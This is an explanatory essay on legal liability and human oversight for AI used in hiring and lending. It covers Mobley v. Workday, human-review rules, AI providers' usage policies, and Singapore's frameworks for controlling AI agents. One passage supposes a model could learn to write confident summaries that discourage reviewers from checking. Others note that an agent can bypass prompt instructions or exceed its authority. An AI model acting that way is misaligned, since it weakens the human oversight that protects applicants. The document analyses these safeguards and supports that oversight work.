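In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued on 12 July, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Such agencies find candidates for employers, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had found the jobs himself. But the federal laws at issue define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's clients delegated a traditional part of hiring to it,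 which was rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. If they did, Workday could be liable as their agent.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows its tool will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers that buy it don't. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what the tool was doing to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Lin wrote that the agency theory exists to close this gap.

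She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. In the terms used earlier, a provider may have to answer for its score, s, but not for a filter, f, that the employer wrote itself.

The ruling decided only whether Mobley's claims were plausible if his allegations were true. He alleged that he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. That suggests automation, but it is weak evidence against Workday's model. The software might have been applying a simple requirement the employer had set, and on Lin's reasoning Workday wouldn't answer for that.

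Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but in that court's circuit, knowing that a policy harms a group isn't enough to prove intent.

### Who was "denied a recommendation"

Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action on 16 May 2025. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

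Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a person with a "low" result could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if Workday's software can't reject anyone by itself. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too, which would determine who could join the lawsuit.

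The order treats having to compete on unequal terms as the harm. An applicant who wants the court to stop the practice therefore doesn't have to show they would have got the job, though their qualifications could matter if they seek damages. This fits bulk scoring well, because few rejected applicants can prove what would have happened if they had been shortlisted.

Certification at this stage was preliminary and only allowed people to receive notice of the case and choose to join. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), an order in October 2026 confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined. Commentators sometimes overstate the collective's size. Chang describes it as aggregating about 1.1 billion applications, but that figure was Workday's estimate of all the applications rejected using its software in the period. One person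 can submit hundreds of applications, and Lin noted that the estimate ignored the limits in the collective's definition.

### Evidence split between two companies

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know how Workday's tools scored people of different ages, races and sexes. They asked Workday for its own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

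Attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that referring to the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive the privilege. So Workday can tell the public that it tests its products rigorously, as it did in a statement quoted in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, without showing the plaintiffs the results.

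Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. That is sensible legal advice, but it could make supervision worse. Engineers and clients need to see differences between groups to correct them, but the more widely a company uses its test results for ordinary business, the harder it becomes to argue that they are confidential legal advice.

Workday's contract with its customers gives them ownership of the applicant data and restricts when Workday may disclose it. When Lin certified the collective in 2025, she expected Workday to be able to use the data to notify applicants, partly because the contract has an exception for court orders. A year later, Beeler held that this exception didn't give Workday "control" of the data, since Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Meanwhile, some of the organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs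 should get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together.

This is a clear example of the problem of many hands. Workday hosts the records but doesn't legally control them, and some of the parties that might supply them refer the plaintiffs back to Workday. The applicants have neither the scores nor the comparisons. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the ruling depended almost entirely on the wording of the contract, which shielded the vendor but may leave employers to produce the data themselves.

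The plaintiffs won one part of the dispute. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, and Beeler ordered it to hand over the workforce reports and compliance records it keeps for the federal government. These documents might show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover only one employer, so they provide little evidence about the hundreds of others.

### Where the case stands

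Several more rulings followed in 2026. On 6 March, Lin dismissed parts of an expanded complaint but let the plaintiffs correct it. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on" and thought other commentators had greatly overstated its importance.

The ruling on 22 June mattered more. Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday had argued that its liability depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. This helps plaintiffs a great deal, since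 they don't first have to prove a case against each employer. Lin also struck out the plaintiffs' new theory, added without permission, that Workday was liable because it used the same procedures to hire its own employees.

In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Other federal appeals courts have held that they can't, so Workday could still win on this point later.

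In September, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked for permission to represent much larger classes of applicants. They argue that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex, Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they also argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide for all applicants at once whether the tools discriminate.

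Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes its brief, in which the company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches the features on and configures them. It also asked Lin to break up the collective of 15,000, arguing that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the members' applications.

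These arguments are serious because if one employer ignores the match rating and another never reads an application marked "low", the same tool affects their applicants very differently. Lin provisionally concluded in 2025 that such differences don't matter much if the tool has a discriminatory effect overall, but she will now look at the evidence more strictly. She plans to hear the request for class certification in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a translated Reuters report.

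No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, or whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent. The company denies the allegations. Even if the applicants lose in March, the matter won't be settled, because they could still sue individually.

### When a provider becomes an agent

An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer can't inspect Workday's model or direct how it ranks people, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. Chang defends the agency theory by arguing that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers keep that right, Chang argues, because they can end the contract, switch features off, audit results and override individual outcomes.

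This works as a reading of American agency law, but it would cover almost any software company, because customers can cancel their subscriptions and switch off features. Control therefore can't distinguish Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. That distinction has to rest on Chang's second test, which concerns how much weight the provider's output carries in the decision.

A provider acts as an agent when its tool rejects people before anyone sees their applications, while a company that supplies a database without scores or filters is only selling a tool. Products that make recommendations to a recruiter fall between these cases. Chang would treat their providers as agents if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations, even if they are formally free to do so.

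That is very close to the CJEU's test in the SCHUFA case, and it has the same drawback that the provider's legal position depends on how each client uses its output. This is awkward but not absurd, because a provider can ask its clients for their override rates to assess its position, and it would have good reason to object when a client stops reading applications.

Chang also points to regulations that California adopted in October 2025 under its employment discrimination law. They define an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. The agreement between Lin, the state's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang suggests, because the plaintiffs' lawyers would have supported the theory anyway and California finalised its wording after Lin's first order.

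*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, may avoid the question of who decided. Applicants are suing another provider of hiring software under consumer-report laws instead of discrimination law. Eightfold recommends candidates to recruiters and doesn't reject anyone itself, so an agency claim would have been harder. If the applicants win, they would gain rights over the report about them, much as American borrowers have rights over their credit reports, but they wouldn't have proved that it was discriminatory.

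### Regulators and the human reviewer

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026 that leave responsibility with the financial institution, even when it buys the model. A draft from November 2025 had asked institutions to rate each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

This is the first of the three arrangements, and its main weakness is less serious in banking than elsewhere. A large bank can demand information from a provider, and MAS can inspect the bank, whereas MAS may have no power over a software company abroad. But a small lender could still have to answer for faults it can't find. MAS guidelines aren't legally binding and don't entitle a customer to compensation, although how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk.

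British and Californian rules put more weight on whether a person was properly involved. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

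California's privacy regulations are more specific. A business can say that a human was involved only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

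If these conditions aren't met, the rules on automated decisions apply to significant decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses already making such decisions automatically have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using the system, and people have a right to information about it and often a right to opt out.

California's test is the better of the two because an auditor can check each part. A loan officer who sees a score but doesn't understand what it means fails the first condition, and the provider may be at fault if it never explained the score. A manager who releases a list of 35,000 names with one click fails the second. In the earlier shortlist example, even if staff studied the top 60,000 people carefully, the 940,000 below the cut-off would have had no human involvement.

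Neither test measures whether the reviewer improves decisions. A reviewer could meet all three Californian conditions and still do worse than the algorithm, as most of the bail judges described earlier did. The tests also give organisations an incentive to add a reviewer, since a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules for automated ones. The applicant could then lose the right to opt out or to demand intervention, even if the reviewer catches few errors. That reviewer could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's errors.

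Financial regulators also expressed doubts in 2026 about relying on a human in the loop, and the evidence on reviewers supports those doubts. A bank that has a person review every decision has met a formal requirement, but the bank's supervisor would learn more by asking how many of the model's errors the reviewer catches.

### What an indemnity can't settle

Companies often deal with these uncertainties by contract. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain losses of the other. Chang argues that if the law makes a provider liable, the provider and its clients can use indemnities to redistribute the cost, as Workday already does with its customers. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to review their indemnities and audit rights now, because employers are likely to remain targets for discrimination claims whatever happens to Workday.

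Suppose a court orders an employer to pay rejected applicants $2 million, and the model provider has agreed to indemnify the employer for up to one year's fees, or $300,000. The employer owes the applicants the full $2 million whether or not the provider pays. If the provider does pay, the employer's loss falls to $1.7 million.

People harmed by a decision generally can't enforce the indemnity, because the provider made that promise to the employer. If the employer goes bankrupt, they may recover very little, even if the provider is solvent and caused most of the harm. Lin's court has yet to decide the separate legal question of whether the provider owes them anything.

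An indemnity can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. An employer that expects full repayment has less reason to check the model, and a provider whose clients bear every loss has less reason to improve it. Splitting the losses according to what each party controls would be better. The provider would pay more when a faulty update caused the harm, and the employer would pay more when its cut-off did.

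A contract can still help the people being scored. It can require both companies to keep their records of each decision for as long as someone could bring a claim. It can name one company to receive complaints and require the other to help answer them. It can also state which company will produce the records when a court asks for them, so that applicants don't spend years finding out who has them.

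## How general-purpose models and AI agents change the division

The providers described so far sell a score for one purpose. Many deployers now use a general-purpose language model instead, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, which can read, summarise and advise on almost anything. A bank might use the same model to write marketing emails and to assess loan applications, and the company that trained it may not know about either use.

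A general-purpose model gives the deployer more authority. Visa chose to predict travel, but a bank that uses a language model decides what to ask in a prompt, the written instructions it gives the model. Adding "treat irregular income as a warning sign" could lead the bank to reject thousands of self-employed applicants. The effect is much like raising the cut-off, but the change looks like a small edit to a document, so staff may not think to test it first. Under the EU AI Act, giving a general-purpose system this job can also make the bank the legal provider.

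The company that trained the model can still change outcomes. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update a model's weights, safety layers and built-in instructions after release, while deployers change their prompts and the documents the model uses. A third company, the integrator, may build the application that connects the model to the deployer's data. If refusals suddenly rise, any of the three could be the cause. The bank therefore has to record the prompt and the documents used as well as the model version. Even then, it may be unable to reproduce an old decision, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

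### Finding something to set a cut-off on

A language model answers in text, so the bank may have no score, s, to compare with a cut-off, t. The bank can ask the model to state its confidence, but Chatrath and colleagues found that stated confidence is much more informative for some models than for others.

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe two other methods. The deployer can ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate how widely they spread:

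H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers agree, two say something else and one says a third thing, H is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed. Alternatively, the deployer can check the answer against reference documents. If they support three of its four claims, the answer gets 0.75, and a deployer with a cut-off of 0.85 would send it to a reviewer.

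Asking the model the same question repeatedly can't catch a mistake it makes every time, and checking its answer against documents works only if the documents are right. The scores from both checks measure doubt about the answer, not the chance that an applicant will repay, so they help the bank choose cases for review but don't replace a credit score.

### Dividing authority through usage policies

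A provider that doesn't know what its customers are doing can still restrict them through a usage policy they agree to follow. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. The policy sets requirements for eleven high-risk areas, including credit, insurance, housing and employment.

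In credit, these requirements apply when a deployer uses Claude to approve or refuse a loan, set its terms, or assess creditworthiness for such a decision. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the deployer acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision, and the deployer must tell the applicant that it used AI.

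PDPC lets the deployer choose a level of oversight by weighing the possible harm, but Anthropic requires human-in-the-loop oversight for credit recommendations. Its customers can't choose human-over-the-loop instead, however good their monitoring is. In criminal justice, Anthropic prohibits using its models even to suggest decisions about detention or release, although it may agree to different terms with some government customers.

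The policy allows a few exceptions for decisions that are wholly favourable to the person affected. An insurer can let Claude pay a claim in full without review, but needs a person to reduce the payment. Loans aren't among the exceptions, so a bank must review approvals as well as refusals. That makes some sense, because an approval can hurt a borrower who can't afford the repayments.

More troubling, the requirements also don't cover internal analysis that stops short of the final recommendation, or fixed rules that the model applies without judging the individual. A bank could have Claude read an applicant's payslips and pass the figures to the bank's own formula, then refuse the applicant based on the result. Arguably the policy doesn't require anyone to review that refusal, even if a misread payslip caused it.

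Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited these duties to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. But the company's current policy applies them to anyone who uses its products for a high-risk recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include credit, employment, insurance and housing. OpenAI doesn't specify who must do the review, what they need to know, or whether they must be able to change the result, so a clerk who confirms each refusal after ten seconds might satisfy the wording. OpenAI also prohibits evaluating people by their "personal traits", including by profiling, but doesn't explain how this applies to ordinary credit assessment, so a bank should ask OpenAI before building a system for it.

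Neither company can easily check that the review takes place. A loan officer reviews the recommendation inside the bank, after the model has produced it, so the provider can't tell from the model's output how long the officer spent on the file, if any time at all. Both companies monitor use and can cut off a customer, and a provider might recognise from the text it processes that a customer is assessing loans. It could also ask for override rates, but neither policy requires customers to report them.

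OpenAI's changelog shows that developers once had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement in November, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Advance review would have told OpenAI which decisions its models informed, though reviewing every application by hand would have become difficult as their number grew.

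### Why agents strain both kinds of oversight

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out using tools such as databases, web browsers and email. DBS, OCBC and UOB are redesigning work such as customer onboarding and compliance around agents, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*.

Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a month and its agent takes 40 actions on each, for a total of 2,000,000 actions. If each approval took three minutes, the lender would need the 833 reviewers calculated earlier. At 15 seconds each, it would still need about 69 reviewers, who would spend most of their time approving database lookups.

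Checking only the outcomes has the opposite problem. If the agent gets each action right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a file without any mistake is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

A third of the files would contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but a wrong income figure near the start affects every later step. The agent will already have sent the refusal letters by the time a monthly report shows that refusals have risen.

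### Whether oversight wears people down

Asking people to approve fewer actions would help with volume, but they still have to do it well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them:

1. Good oversight requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the underlying task.
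2. Agents ask for approval often and produce more than people can read, so reviewers tire and take shortcuts.
3. Because the agent does the work, reviewers get less practice and lose skill.
4. The longer people supervise agents, therefore, the less able they are to catch mistakes, especially rare ones.

The argument extends a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves operators least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and ran no experiment. In one study they review, experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

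The second step is well supported and fits the earlier evidence on automation bias. The third is weaker, because brain activity during essay writing is little evidence of whether an experienced loan officer will still notice a misread payslip. To establish the conclusion, researchers would need to measure how many errors the same reviewers catch before and after months of supervising an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a provider trains its model on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward answers that are easy to approve, and the model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Careless review at one bank could then make the model worse for other deployers. The risk is plausible, but they don't show that this has happened.

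Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that tired reviewers may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can anchor their judgement.

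Their remedies divide the work between developers and deployers. Developers can group related actions so that a person reviews them together, or have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Deployers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the task without AI. They can also separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's output is approved.

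The most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of d in the break-even condition, which is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, d is about 60%, although with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The bank must ensure that no planted file affects a real applicant. It should also include correct files with known answers, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

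### Singapore's approval checkpoints

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at "significant checkpoints":

- high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or legal matters
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages
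- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job
- actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above a set amount

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, without long logs. That reduces fatigue, but a reviewer who sees only a summary may miss an error in the documents behind it. In version 1.5, published in May, IMDA suggests adding a confidence score or a description of the risk to requests, and asking reviewers to justify high-risk approvals in writing. It also suggests tracking override rates and response times for signs of rubber-stamping or fatigue.

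Version 1.5 makes two particularly sensible additions. The system should block the action if the approver can't be reached, and the software around the agent should enforce approval where possible, because an agent can bypass or drop an instruction in its prompt.

The updated framework includes a case study from Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate.

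IMDA says the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Model developers and other suppliers have obligations mainly through contracts, which should cover matters such as security and performance. If a contract leaves gaps or the deployer can't see enough of how the agent works, the deployer should restrict the agent or reconsider using it. Within the deploying organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, and the staff who use them follow the rules and report faults. The organisation must tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for.

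Like the MAS guidelines, this puts most of the burden on the deployer. IMDA's "end users" are the people who use the agent, so the scheme leaves out anyone who only receives the agent's refusal letter.

### SAFR and checks before an action

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a more technical proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The group included OCBC, HSBC, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, including those that approve credit applications.

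SAFR places a check between each decision an agent makes and the resulting action. It has four parts:

- an identity layer, which confirms what the agent is and what it may do
- a repository of the rules that apply to it
- an engine that compares each proposed action with those rules
- a log that records every decision

The engine can allow an action automatically, allow it but flag it for review, or pause it. Whoever writes the rules is therefore over the loop, and whoever must release a paused action is in the loop. If the agent does something its owners didn't intend, the log holds the evidence the bank needs to investigate and put things right.

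This is a good way to stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but it doesn't show that an authorised action is correct. An agent with permission to refuse loans under $10,000 could wrongly refuse an applicant and still pass every check. SAFR also isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what MAS expects of banks (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions*, 2026).

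### A loan refusal, step by step

Suppose a bank's agent assembles a loan file, recommends a refusal and sends the letter. The bank could supervise it like this:

| What the agent does | Supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collects documents and the credit record | Aggregate | The step is easy to repeat, and access limits can keep the agent within the file |
| Reads income and debts from the documents | Aggregate, with random checks | Staff can measure accuracy and correct mistakes before a decision |
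| Runs the bank's affordability formula | Aggregate | Ordinary software gives the same answer each time, so the bank can test it in advance |
| Recommends a refusal | A person approves | It is a judgement about one person, and a mistake could do serious harm |
| Drafts the letter | The same person approves it with the decision | The reasons given must be the ones the reviewer accepted |
| Sends the letter | Software blocks it until the approval is on record | It is hard to undo, but a second approval would add nothing |

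OCBC's private bank, one of IMDA's case studies, already divides a similar task this way. Its AI agents extract figures and draft a memo on the source of a customer's wealth, but people check the financial assessment and make the final decision.

The reading step can decide the case, even though it looks routine. Suppose an applicant earns $2,100 every two weeks, or $4,550 a month, and pays $1,050 a month on existing debts. Those payments are 23% of her income, well below the bank's 40% limit. If the agent mistakes her biweekly pay for a monthly salary, it calculates 50% and recommends a refusal. Because the summary is clear and the arithmetic is correct, a reviewer who reads only the summary will probably approve the recommendation, but one who opens the payslip has a good chance of seeing the mistake.

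The bank should therefore show the reviewer the original documents and ask for a view before revealing the recommendation. It can also have software compare the income in each file with deposits in the applicant's account, and refer files with large differences to staff. The reasons in the letter should come from the formula and the reviewer's notes. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

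Many lenders can afford this. If 15,000 of the 50,000 monthly applications are recommended for refusal and each takes ten minutes to review, the bank needs about 21 reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, the bank would also have to review the 35,000 recommended approvals. If each of those takes three minutes, it would need about 35 reviewers in total. At $5,000 a month per reviewer, the cost would be roughly $3.50 per application.

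If no reviewer is available, the bank holds the letter until one is. A day's delay may annoy an applicant, but a wrong refusal could make her lose a house, and a correction next week might come too late. The staff who supervise the agent as a whole should track how often reviewers correct the income figure. If most corrections involve people paid every two weeks, the bank should fix the prompt and recheck its earlier refusals of those applicants.
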